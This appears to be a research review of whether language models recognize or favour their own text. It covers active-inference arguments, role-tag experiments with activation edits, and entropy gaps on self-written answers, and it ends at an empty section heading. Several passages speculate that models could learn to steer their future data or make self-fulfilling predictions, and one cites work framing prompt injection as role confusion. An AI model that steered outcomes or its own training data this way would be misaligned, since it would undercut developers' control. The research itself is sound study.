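Some researchers expect language models to become actors simply because their outputs return to them as inputs. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) draws on active inference, a theory from cognitive science in which a system can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its inputs either by revising its model of the world or by acting on the world to change those inputs. A language model seems to do only the first, but people publish its output, carry out its plans and pick up its phrasing, and later models learn from the resulting text.

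In their example, a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Many users learn the explanation, and it spreads to papers and blogs, making their text more like the model's output. Training the next version on those pages then strengthens whatever computation produces the explanation.

Kulveit and Hadshar are confident that models influence the text that later models see, and moderately confident that this feedback loop will close. In 2023 they considered it open, because developers trained models only occasionally and on old data. They expected continuous learning, internet access and greater similarity between successive models to close it. They label the consequences speculative, including that models will become more aware of themselves and make the world more like their predictions. They add that none of this requires a model to want anything. Kulveit likewise concludes in *Bridging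 Predictive Minds* that language models fit active inference, except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects.

The formula example shows influence without intention, but each version still learns to predict text that existed before its training started, as a faithful predictor would. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) calls such training consequence-blind. It does not reward a model for choosing a word that would make the rest of the text easier to predict, because the model's choice does not change that text.

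A comment under that essay gives a toy example. Suppose that in the data a first digit of 0 is always followed by a second digit of 0, while a first digit of 1 is followed by something hard to predict. A system that chose its outputs for their consequences would favour 0 as the first digit, since that makes the second easy to predict. Pretraining doesn't encourage this, because the model predicts the second digit from the true first digit, not from its own guess.

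Pretraining teaches a model to prepare for later words, which is easy to confuse with choosing words for their effects. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) points out that training adjusts the computation at each token to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. A model can therefore work on a hard problem several words before the answer appears. This changes the model's internal computation but does not train it to steer the text towards easy problems.

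*How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that the argument weakens once the training data include text by language models. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it is conclusive even for human data. The model's predictions never influenced its training text, so training gave it no incentive either to take such influence into account or to ignore it. In their example, a model's prediction that the stock market will fall leads people to sell, which causes the fall. A model that looked for such self-fulfilling predictions would favour outcomes that are stable and easy to predict, whether or not they are good for anyone.

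Good behaviour so far may not settle the question either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls a learner's incentives to change its own future data hidden if the learner behaves as though they were absent, and warns that a change in the training procedure can reveal them.

A commenter on Kulveit and Hadshar's post argues that the loop is already closed within a single conversation, since a model reads every word it writes. This is correct, but the model's weights don't change during the conversation, so the loop doesn't teach the model to choose words for their later effects. Training that rewards whole replies does, because it reinforces early sentences that lead to better endings. Such training turns a predictor into an actor more directly than the slow circulation of text through the web does. It also has a different target, since it favours replies that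 score well, whether or not they are predictable.

Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, agreed in another reply that a predictor trained on the consequences of its own output would learn to influence them, but asked where its goals would come from. Reducing prediction error favours a predictable world but not any particular one, just as certainty about "yes" and certainty about "no" score equally well in the last column of the table. Kulveit guessed that in animals evolution fixed some expectations, such as having a normal body temperature or not being hungry, and that these work as goals because the animal acts to make them true. A language model would need something comparable, and post-training might supply it.

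*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) builds a definition of action on the same idea. An action is roughly a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". This condition alone would count every text generator as an actor, since a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 makes "yes" appear 99 times in 100. The essay therefore also requires the predictor to have learned that believing the statement leads to it coming true. A model that merely recognises low-temperature text would become more confident on its own output without having learned this.

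## The same message placed in the model's turn or in someone else's

A chatbot receives its earlier replies as assistant turns, so the markers around those turns are the most direct sign in the input of which words it should treat as its own. Li and colleagues at the University of Sydney tested the effect of these markers by placing the same text in an assistant, a user and a system message. They then compared the model's internal states, its predictions and its answers about who had written the text. Because the researchers supplied the text, the experiment tests the effect of role, and a model can "recognize its own message" without having written it.

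### One text in three roles

Each of the 150 texts is a neutral description of 49 to 65 tokens. One describes a ledger page with three entries and a blank space at the bottom. None contains "I" or "you", names a role or gives an instruction, so the wording doesn't suggest a particular writer. The researchers used half of the texts for estimation and kept the other 75, which share no wording with the first half, for testing.

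In the main version, the text opens the conversation, and a user message follows with a question or the request "Please respond based on the above." Assistants seldom speak first, so the researchers also ran a natural order, in which the user begins by asking for a short description. In the main version, they tested 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers, with between 7 billion and 320 billion parameters. In the natural order, they tested 17 models, 14 of which were also in the main version.

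Any change early in a conversation shifts later predictions a little, even if it has nothing to do with roles. To measure this shift, the researchers kept the text in a user message and changed one ordinary word in the sentence before it, such as "hospital's" to "school's" in "The following is the hospital's record:". They used 32 such pairs of words.

### The self-index

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. If the model treats the assistant's role as special, the states for the assistant version of a text should lie far from those for the user and system versions, which should lie close together. Li and colleagues measure this with a ratio of distances:

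R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each, R_A is 0.25. The corresponding ratios for the user and system versions are both 1.6.

A layer has what the researchers call a self-index if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the held-out texts. A model has a self-index if any layer after the first third of the network has one, either on the text itself or at the point where the model begins its answer. Thirteen of the 25 models have one. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, R_A was the smallest ratio at all 64 layers in all 75 texts. Raising the threshold to 90% gives the same 13 models, and lowering it to 70% adds three.

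The researchers then compared next-token predictions at each position, leaving out control tokens such as the end-of-turn marker. For each model, they took the KL divergence between the assistant version and each external version (user or system), divided it by the divergence between the two external versions, and kept the smaller ratio. A ratio above 1 means the assistant version differs from both external versions by more than they differ from each other.

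| | No self-index | Self-index without recognition | Self-index and recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Divergence of the assistant version, relative to that between user and system (median) | 0.46 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Extra share of the difference that lasts to the end of the text | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.14 |

Role changes predictions in both groups. The median of 0.46 in the first group means that the assistant version is usually close to one of the external versions, and the user or system version differs most. In these models, which have no self-index, changing an ordinary word elsewhere in the prompt shifted predictions 81% as much as moving the text from the assistant's turn to the user's, compared with only 8% in the models that recognize the assistant's message.

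The last row of the table shows how long the difference persists. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant and external versions was 99% as large in the last third of the text as in the first third. The difference between the user and system versions had halved, and the effect of an ordinary word had fallen to 39% of its size in the first third.

These measurements are not independent. For small differences between states at the last layer, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so if the assistant version is three times as far from the others as they are from each other, its divergence should be about nine times as large. Across the 25 models, the exponent was 1.57 (95% interval 1.25 to 2.13), which would make the divergence about 5.6 times as large. The divergence confirms that the internal difference reaches the output, where it could have cancelled out.

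### Asking who wrote the message

To test recognition, the researchers asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system, in varying order. A model passed if it chose "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for the assistant version than for either of the other versions.

Seven models passed. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first, chose "you" for 97% of the assistant versions and none of the others. LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, though it chose "you" for only 17% of the assistant versions, compared with 5% for the others. Six models had a self-index but failed. Without reasoning, one of them, GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave "you" nearly the same probability for the assistant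 version (0.55) as for an external one (0.54).

All seven models that passed were among the 13 with a self-index. Li and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.004 that this would happen by chance, but the true probability is probably higher because they treat the 25 models as independent and several come from the same family. The pattern also held in the natural order, where the user speaks first, although different models passed. Google's Gemma-4-31B had no self-index in the main version and failed. In the natural order, it had one at the start of its answer in 40 of its 60 layers, and it passed. Whether a model has a self-index can therefore depend on the conversation it is given.

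The question is easier than it looks because the option names the AI assistant. A model only has to match the assistant's role to that option, without any knowledge of its own writing. A model that could detect where the texts came from would have reason to deny writing any of them. A low rate of "you" therefore shows that a model failed to read the conversation's record of who said what, but not necessarily that it was wrong about where the words came from.

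### Editing the internal states

A pattern across models can't show that the self-index produces the answers, so the researchers edited the index. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. They then ran one version with its values along these directions replaced by the other version's, leaving the rest of its state unchanged. Removal gives the assistant version the user version's values, and installation does the reverse. They did this in six models, one of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of seven configurations.

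After removal, no configuration answered "you" for more than 7% of the assistant versions. Installation made all seven configurations answer "you" more often for user messages. In six of them, it closed between 52% and 126% of the original gap between the two versions, but in GLM-5.3-Flash it closed only 9%, or 21% with 64 directions per layer. Replacing eight random directions had much smaller effects in most models, but in MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B one random set closed 36% of the gap, so some of the answers were easy to change.

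The same kind of edit also changed next-token predictions when no one asked about authorship. Removing the role information eliminated 74% to 94% of the divergence between predictions for the assistant and user versions. Installing the assistant role in a user message moved its predictions 50% to 98% of the way towards those for an assistant message, while edits along random directions moved them by at most 10%. This is strong evidence that role causes the change in predictions, because the words stay the same and the edit alters only a few components of the model's internal state that carry the role.

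To check for general damage, they asked the models for the last number in the message and for the product of two unrelated two-digit numbers. Every configuration answered at least 93% of these questions correctly in every role and under every edit. A faithful predictor should also answer correctly in every role, because 34 × 57 has the same answer whoever wrote the previous message. Role can still change the probabilities of many tokens without changing which one is most likely.

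### A game that depends on who is speaking

The researchers also tested whether models use the role when nobody asks about it. In a number-guessing game, a player called the setter thinks of a secret number and the other player guesses it. The writer of one message claims to be the setter, and the user then tells the model to make its move. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message was in the assistant's turn and guess a number if it was in the user's turn.

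Five of the seven configurations told the two cases apart under at least one of two versions of the instructions, which gave nine combinations for the editing experiment. No edit changed the model's behaviour in the wrong direction, and in each combination at least one edit changed it in the right direction. The effects varied a good deal:

| Configuration and version of the instructions | Change in how often the model acts as setter after removal | Change after installation |
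|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, second version | −100 points | +20 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, second version | −36 points | +72 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, second version | 0 | +25 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning, first version | −41 points | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, second version | 0 | +66 points |

The zeros suggest that these models have other ways of working out who the setter is. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B had passed the recognition test, so they could report a role, but they didn't reliably act on it. In the trial games they acted as the setter at least 88% of the time, whoever had made the announcement.

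The game doesn't require a model to treat its own words as special. The announcements contain sentences such as "I'm the setter for this game", and any competent predictor of conversations has to work out who "I" refers to. An outside predictor would also expect a player who claimed to be the setter to keep playing as one.

### Extra formatting in the assistant's message

Besides naming the role, many templates add formatting to earlier assistant messages that they don't add to user or system messages, most often an empty block where the model's reasoning would have gone. The templates of all seven models that passed the recognition test in the main version add something before the assistant's text.

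Removing the formatting can remove most of the effect. When the researchers rendered the assistant version without its empty reasoning block, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off kept the self-index at only nine layers, all in the first fifth of the network, and no longer had one by the study's criterion. Its probability of answering "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning on, the self-index remained at 51 layers on the text, and the model still chose "you" for 63% of the assistant versions.

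DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B shows a similar dependence. Its template adds a token after the assistant's text. Because the model reads from left to right, this token can't affect its states on the text. The model has no self-index at any layer while it reads the text, but it has one at all 80 layers when it begins its answer.

Results from other models show that the formatting isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers made gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b ignore the added tokens, the models still chose "you" for 61% and 94% of the assistant versions, down from 77% and 97%. Microsoft's phi-4 and IBM's Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index with no added formatting, as does Gemma-4-31B in the natural order. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B has no self-index, even though its template puts tags around the assistant's text.

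Only assistant messages contain an empty reasoning block, so a faithful predictor could reasonably use it as a sign of role. But the block makes it harder to explain why models differ. Qwen3.6-27B shares its architecture with Qwen3.8-27B but has no self-index. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from training, perhaps from rewards for acting inside software that returns the results of a model's actions. However, the models' templates also differ, since the older model's adds nothing to assistant messages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of formatting.

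### Whether unequal training explains the difference

A model may treat the assistant's message differently simply because prompt masking has given it extra training at writing in that role. Developers still use prompt masking. Researchers used it to fine-tune Qwen3 models in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), and one reason given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is that training on prompts can lead a model to memorize them.

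Li and colleagues consider seven alternative explanations of their results. Only one addresses this possibility directly, and it rules out only the simplest version.

| Alternative explanation | Evidence against it | What it implies about unequal training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra formatting sets the message apart | Two models have a self-index without it, and installation works in user messages, which lack it | Nothing |
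| Any two roles differ this much | User and system versions differ by 1.2 to 2.9 times as much as ordinary words do, with no trend across the three groups | Nothing, since developers usually train neither role |
| The trained format makes every chat model predict differently in the assistant's turn | Twelve chat models have no self-index | Training on the assistant's turn is not enough by itself |
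| Models don't use the edited directions | Edits change answers about who wrote the message | Nothing |
| The directions serve only that question | Edits change moves in the game | Nothing |
| Edits damage the reading of the message | Models still report its last number | Nothing |
| Edits damage computation in general | Models still multiply correctly | Nothing |

The comparison of user and system messages is the weakest evidence against the explanation that unequal training caused the self-index. If that explanation were right, those two roles should resemble each other and the assistant's should differ from both, which is the pattern in the 13 models. The better evidence is that 12 chat models lack a self-index. But developers differ in how much they train the assistant's turn, on what, and with what rewards, and the study doesn't measure any of this, so enough training of the right kind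 could still be the cause. The four tests of the edits show that models use the difference between roles, regardless of what caused it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides direct evidence that training data can make a model respond very differently to the same text depending on whose turn it appears in. The study placed the same error, such as "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply. On average, 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering reached the correct answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own turn.

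The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, but their training examples contained few corrections. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the typical reply contained no word that marks a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections closed 76% of the gap. A model that accurately predicts polished replies would also predict that the assistant continues without correcting itself, so this effect of role could arise without the model treating its own words specially.

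In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui also found a direction in the internal states that separates the two roles. Shifting the states along this direction, towards those for a user's message, made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. A direction fitted on one set of mathematics problems also worked on others. In Tsui's design, the model continues an unfinished reply in one condition and starts a new one in the other, so the error's position changes along with the role. Tsui therefore claims only an effect of conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. The Sydney experiment avoids this difference because its text is always a complete message followed by the same user message.

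Comparing models before and after post-training would be more informative than comparing different chat models. G. and Lindsey found that placing text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct but had only a modest effect in the base version. This suggests that post-training strengthens the effect of role, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the amount of training on the assistant's turn or what that training rewards. A cleaner test would be to post-train two copies of one base model on the same conversations, one on every turn and the other only on the assistant's turns. If a self-index appeared only in the second copy, training only on the assistant's turns would be the likely cause.

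### What an outside predictor would add

All of these experiments compare a model's behaviour in one role with its behaviour in another. None compares the model with an equally well-informed outside predictor. Such a predictor might also treat the assistant version differently, because people write most user and system messages and an AI writes the assistant's. A ratio of 5.1 would be excessive if the predictor's ratio were 2, but not if it were also 5.

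The outsider could be a separate network trained on complete conversations with the model under study, and equally on every role. It would then process the 75 held-out texts in the same three positions. The comparison would have to use the probabilities themselves, because a divergence doesn't show which tokens became more likely or whether the prediction became more confident. Two predictors could have the same ratio even if the role shifted their predictions in opposite directions.

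Something close to this outsider already exists for the user's role. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained a base model to write the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, then tested it on conversations with other users, giving it a summary of what each user wanted. Its average surprise on the users' words was 1.47 nats per token, compared with 3.06 for Llama3-8b-Instruct, a chat model of the same size prompted to play the user. A chat model can thus predict users poorly, which may partly explain the difference between its assistant and user predictions.

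Hardly anyone sends a chatbot descriptions of imaginary ledger pages or receives them from one, so the data give little evidence of what should come next in either role. Passages that users often paste and assistants often write, such as definitions or short programs, would give the outsider more evidence. The texts would also have to vary in style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that in four model architectures, the internal signs of role followed a text's style more than its role tags. The Sydney experiment holds style constant by using neutral texts, so it can't show whether style or role tags would have more influence if a message in the assistant's turn read as though a user had written it.

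## How models continue their own text and other models' text

Li and colleagues varied the role of a message and kept its words fixed. Testing whether it matters who wrote a message requires keeping the role fixed and changing the writer. G. and Lindsey did this by having five chat models process answers from themselves and from one another, and measuring how confident the models' next-token predictions were.

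### Five models reading one another's answers

The five models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, DeepSeek-67B-Chat, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and Gemma-2-27B-it. Each answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do I make a good cup of coffee?" and "What causes earthquakes?" Each model then read all five models' answers, placed in the assistant's turn. When a model reads a finished answer, it still computes a distribution for the next token at each position, but the next token is taken from the answer rather than sampled from that distribution. G. and Lindsey averaged the entropy of these distributions.

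All five models had their lowest entropy on their own answers. If each reader's lowest value had fallen on one of the five writers at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 3,125. The result also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that one model's prose is easy for every model to predict, because the same writer would then have come out lowest for every reader. For the same reason, a difference between the writers' sampling temperatures can't explain the pattern by itself. A low temperature shared by all five writers could still strengthen the pattern, because each text would then contain even more of the tokens to which its own writer gives the highest probability.

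Entropy per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, therefore warn against comparing raw values between model families. The five-model comparison avoids this problem when one looks at a single reader at a time, because that reader uses the same tokenizer on all five writers' text.

G. and Lindsey also tested Llama with the answers in the user's turn and with no template. In both formats, Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, though by a smaller margin than in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on these answers as on those of the other models, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the lower entropy. But the post-trained model wrote the answers, so this test can't show whether a base model predicts its own text more confidently than text from other sources.

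### Three comparisons of different sizes

According to the study's abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy. This gap is much larger than the one between a model's own answers and other models' answers. It seems to come from a separate measurement, in which five chat models held conversations on 30 topics with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the user. Entropy was far lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's.

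| Comparison | What differs between the two sides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model's own assistant turns and a simulated user's turns | Writer, role and kind of text | Much lower entropy in the assistant's turns, probably the source of the ratio of three to four |
| Llama's own chat answers and web pages without a template | Writer, template and kind of text | Median entropy of 0.02 nats on its answers and 1.74 on web pages |
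| A model's own answers and other models' answers to the same questions, in the same format | Writer | 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on its own answers, for models of about 70 billion parameters |

Only the last comparison isolates the effect of who wrote the text. Its gap is small but not negligible. A reduction of 0.1 nats corresponds to about 10% fewer equally likely choices for the next token, and 0.4 nats to about 33% fewer. If a model has an entropy of 0.3 nats on its own answers, a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats makes its entropy on other models' answers 1.3 to 2.3 times as high. The rest of a threefold or fourfold difference would have to come from role and the kind of text. For example, a user's next question is hard to predict even for someone who knows the user well.

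Researchers already knew that post-training lowers entropy. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) reports a mean entropy of 1.48 for a base model and 0.96 for its post-trained version. Yang and colleagues measure the change with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy, which gives the effective number of choices per token. Post-training usually made it two to five times smaller, and at the start of a reply it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. G. and Lindsey add that the reduction depends on the context, and that a post-trained model remains fairly uncertain when predicting web text.

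### Model size

G. and Lindsey tested how the gap changes with model size, using two or three post-trained models in each of four size classes. They compared each model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on the answers of the five models above. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no gap, and their entropy was sometimes slightly higher on their own text. The gap grew with each size class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters.

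Larger models may simply make more detailed predictions about text and be more sensitive to small departures from them. But the design changes both the model predicting the text and the model that wrote it. The study compared Gemma-2-2B-it's answers with those of models at least ten times its size, but compared the largest models' answers with others of similar quality. If small models write less coherently, their own text may be harder for any model to predict, which would hide an advantage from familiarity. A fairer test would compare each model's answers with those of other models in its own class.

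### Stages of post-training

OLMo-3 32B is useful because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy after each stage of training. The institute trained the base model first on example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. G. and Lindsey had each copy read its own text and the answers of the five models.

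| Copy of OLMo-3 32B | Assistant's turn | User's turn and no template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy on its own text | Higher entropy on its own text |
| After DPO | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After training on checkable rewards | Gap somewhat wider | Gap wider, with the largest changes here |

Here the base model was given its own text, unlike the base version of Llama. Even so, it may have an advantage on its own text that doesn't show up as a gap. A base model's text tends to be loose and varied, while the five chat models write polished answers that most readers find easier to predict, and this difference could cancel the advantage.

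The same problem affects the later stages. The five models' answers stayed the same throughout, but OLMo's own text changed with every stage, probably becoming more uniform. Yang and colleagues measured such a change in the older OLMo-2 models on a story-writing task. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If OLMo-3's prose also became more regular, its entropy on its own text would fall even if authorship had no effect on its predictions. One could check this by measuring Qwen's or Gemma's entropy on the text from each stage. If that also fell from one stage to the next, part of OLMo's gap would come from the text itself and not from OLMo having written it.

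The regularity of the prose alone can't easily explain why the gap reversed outside the assistant's turn after supervised fine-tuning. The texts were the same in all three formats, so the copy must have processed them differently depending on role. Supervised fine-tuning typically corrects the model's predictions only in the assistant's turns, which would explain why its confidence rises there first. It is less clear why DPO spreads the effect to the other formats, but G. and Lindsey suggest the reason may be that it trains on preferences rather than on prediction accuracy.

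Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both use replies that the model didn't write during that training, so a model can acquire the gap without practice on its own output. G. and Lindsey find this surprising and offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to recognise its own text. Post-training makes the model more confident in assistant text, so more of the tokens there are unsurprising. Even base models become more confident after unsurprising tokens, which lowers entropy further.

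### Surprise as the mechanism

This explanation depends on a link between how surprising a token is and how uncertain the model is about the token after it. Earlier evidence for the link came from the base version of Llama, whose entropy falls as it reads text sampled at a low temperature. G. and Lindsey then tested single tokens. They took a fixed context with entropy H and appended one token with surprise S. They measured the new entropy H′, then repeated this with tokens from twenty ranks of the distribution, from the most likely downwards. An approximately straight line fitted the results:

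(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The first term measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, and a is the model's sensitivity to that excess. The intercept β is the change that follows a token exactly as surprising as expected. The sensitivity was similar for the post-trained model in a chat, the same model on web text and the base model on web text. The intercept was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative for the post-trained model in a chat. The table illustrates this with invented values: an entropy of 1 nat, a sensitivity of 0.2 throughout and an intercept of −0.3 in a chat.

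| Surprise of the appended token (nats) | New entropy on web text | New entropy in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The negative intercept may be due more to position than to the assistant's role. The chat measurements come from the start of the reply, when the opening is still uncertain. The first word removes much of that uncertainty. Yang and colleagues also found that post-training makes the branching factor fall more steeply early in a reply. Separating the effects of role and position would require appending tokens both in the middle of a reply and at the start of a user's message.

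The first term can produce a gap between own and other text even when β is zero. Suppose again that writers say "yes" 60% of the time. For a model that predicts 90%, the expected surprise is 0.325 nats, but the average surprise on the writers' text is 0.984 nats, about 200% higher. For a model that predicts 60%, the two are equal. They are also equal for both models on their own samples at temperature 1. An overconfident model should therefore become less certain when it reads others' text, while a well-matched one should not. This would explain why the gap appears after post-training, which Cao and colleagues found lowers a model's entropy and raises its surprise on human text.

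To test for a causal link, G. and Lindsey grouped the internal states of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. They then pushed the model's states partway towards one of these averages in the first 40 of its 80 layers, without changing the text. Pushing towards the high-surprise averages raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards the low-surprise ones lowered it.

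A second set of averages served as a partial control. The model's internal states also contain information about its own entropy, but pushing the states along the directions that encode it hardly changed the output. Entropy targets that spanned 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text, while surprise targets over a similar range moved it by roughly the full amount. The contrast is large, although the two tests used different layers and different strengths of push. The model seems to use its record of how surprising the text was but make little use of its record of its own uncertainty.

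This shows that internal surprise can change entropy in Llama, but not how much of the gap between the model's own text and other text comes from that signal. To measure that, one could have the model read another writer's answer, replace its internal surprise with the values from its own answers, and see how much of the gap disappears. G. and Lindsey claim only that surprise explains part of the effect, and they don't know how the signal changes the output.

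One of their measurements suggests that a model's response to its own text differs by more than a lower value on a single scale. They compared conversations in which Llama had written the assistant's turns with conversations in which Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had, keeping the reading model, template and role the same. The directions that encode surprise and entropy in the first set were almost perpendicular to those in the second. So Llama processes the two kinds of text quite differently, but authorship may not be the reason, because a model of 3 billion parameters also writes quite differently from one of 70 billion. Testing replies from a third model, closer to Llama in ability, would show whether the difference comes from authorship or only from style and quality.

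### Topics settled before the first word

G. and Lindsey looked for the same effect in models' choice of topic. They wrote eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and matched each with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 replies to each open prompt at temperature 1. For all eight open prompts, the post-trained model chose its most common topic more often than the base model chose its own, and it produced fewer distinct topics. They take this as a sign that the post-trained model commits to a topic before it writes the first token.

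Next, G. and Lindsey took the first few words of the model's reply to each specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and inserted them at the start of its reply to either that prompt or the open prompt. The model would have written these words anyway after the specific prompt, but they usually conflict with the topic it chooses after the open one. They then let the model continue and averaged the entropy over tokens 6 to 300 in ten replies per condition. In all eight domains, the post-trained model was less certain when the words followed the open prompt. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the figure caption, section heading and discussion all give this one.) The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a topic removes some of the uncertainty that an open question leaves.

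G. and Lindsey describe the effect as a conflict with a "cached intent", but the experiment can't distinguish such an intent from a strong preference among topics. If the model happened to begin its own answer to the open prompt with "Haggis is", the input would be the same as with the inserted words, and the entropy that followed would be the same too. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an unlikely opening, whether the model or the experimenter wrote it.

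An outside predictor could show the same pattern. If an assistant nearly always talks about pizza when asked to name a food, an answer about haggis suggests that the conversation is unusual. The predictor would have less data on how such answers continue, so its predictions should be less certain. Some of the gap may also come from the two prompts asking for different things. A cleaner comparison would keep the open prompt and insert openings on several topics, from the most to the least common. If only surprise matters, entropy should rise steadily as the topics become rarer.

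G. and Lindsey do have other evidence that Llama stores information about its topic while reading the prompt. When they ask the model whether someone prefilled its reply, its answer depends on internal states outside the directions for surprise and entropy. So Llama could store a topic even if that isn't what raises the entropy.

### Whether ordinary prediction explains the gap

A language model trained mostly on one author's writing should predict that author's text best. The eight copies of GPT-2 in the stylometric experiment showed this pattern with human authors, so the pattern doesn't require a sense of self. A chat model has been trained extensively on one style of answer, and its own text matches that style most closely.

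The closest independent evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who changed the text in a model's context and measured its branching factor. The branching factor usually fell as base and post-trained models continued their own text, meaning that their predictions became more certain. When the researchers replaced the beginning of that text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing. Base models showed this pattern too, so post-training isn't necessary for a model's predictions to become more certain as it continues its own output. However, random tokens are a crude substitute for another author's text, because any reader would find them strange.

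Yang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Cao and colleagues, whose base models became less certain over their own text at temperature 1. Different sampling methods may explain this. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This excludes the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rising uncertainty, so a predictor can be more confident, as it can with text sampled at a low temperature.

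In another test, Yang and colleagues gave a model a task and a partly finished plan, followed by a message about what had happened. When the message reported an event that upset the plan, or contained random noise, the model became less certain about its next step than when everything had gone as expected. All of these messages came from outside the model, so surprise affected its confidence even though authorship stayed the same. The effect was smaller in more heavily post-trained models.

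Another model's words can also make a base model more confident. Yang and colleagues generated text with the base version of Llama-3-70B, but took the next word from the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct whenever the base model was uncertain. After a few such words, mostly near the start, the base model's branching factor dropped. Some of this drop may come from intervening where the model was least certain, since it would probably have become more certain afterwards anyway. Inserting the base model's own choice of word at the same places would show how much the assistant's style contributes.

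In a companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet correctly denies having written them. Low entropy is therefore a sign of familiar text in general. G. also had Llama answer a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then read each answer under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". At first, the model's average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original persona instruction, but the difference had shrunk by the 80th token.

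The hidden-author formula predicts that decline. The model at first predicts text as if the Assistant were writing, then adjusts as evidence for a different speaker builds up. G. offers this interpretation as speculation, and three answers to one question are too few to show how quickly the model usually adjusts. The plotted value is also an average over all the tokens so far, so surprising early tokens keep it high even after the model has adapted.

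The same reasoning applies to the five-model comparison. If a model only has to learn how another model writes, the entropy gap should be widest in the first sentences and narrow as the answer goes on. If it treats its own text specially, the gap could stay constant or grow. Averages over whole answers can't distinguish these cases. A narrowing gap would favour ordinary inference, but a persistent one wouldn't settle the matter, since some of another model's habits may be too hard to pick up from one answer.

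The comparison with the other four models also doesn't control for familiarity with Llama's writing. Llama's weights in effect encode far more of that writing than Qwen has seen, so Llama's advantage on its own text could come entirely from familiarity. A better comparison would be a copy of Qwen trained on many of Llama's answers until it predicted new ones about as well as Llama does. If its entropy on Llama's text then matched Llama's, there would be no difference left to explain by self-recognition. If Llama were still more confident than its accuracy justified, and only on its own text, that overconfidence would be harder to attribute to skill at predicting the text.

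G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models are well behind the frontier and that their prompts are simple. Models now often work as agents, whose context alternates between their own words and outside text such as files, web pages and tool output. If the mechanism is surprise, confidence should drop after an unexpected tool result and recover as the model continues, which would match what Yang and colleagues saw in their single-step test. If models instead recognize their own text, confidence should change at every boundary between their words and outside text, even where the outside text is exactly what the model expected.

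## Whether models can tell which text they wrote

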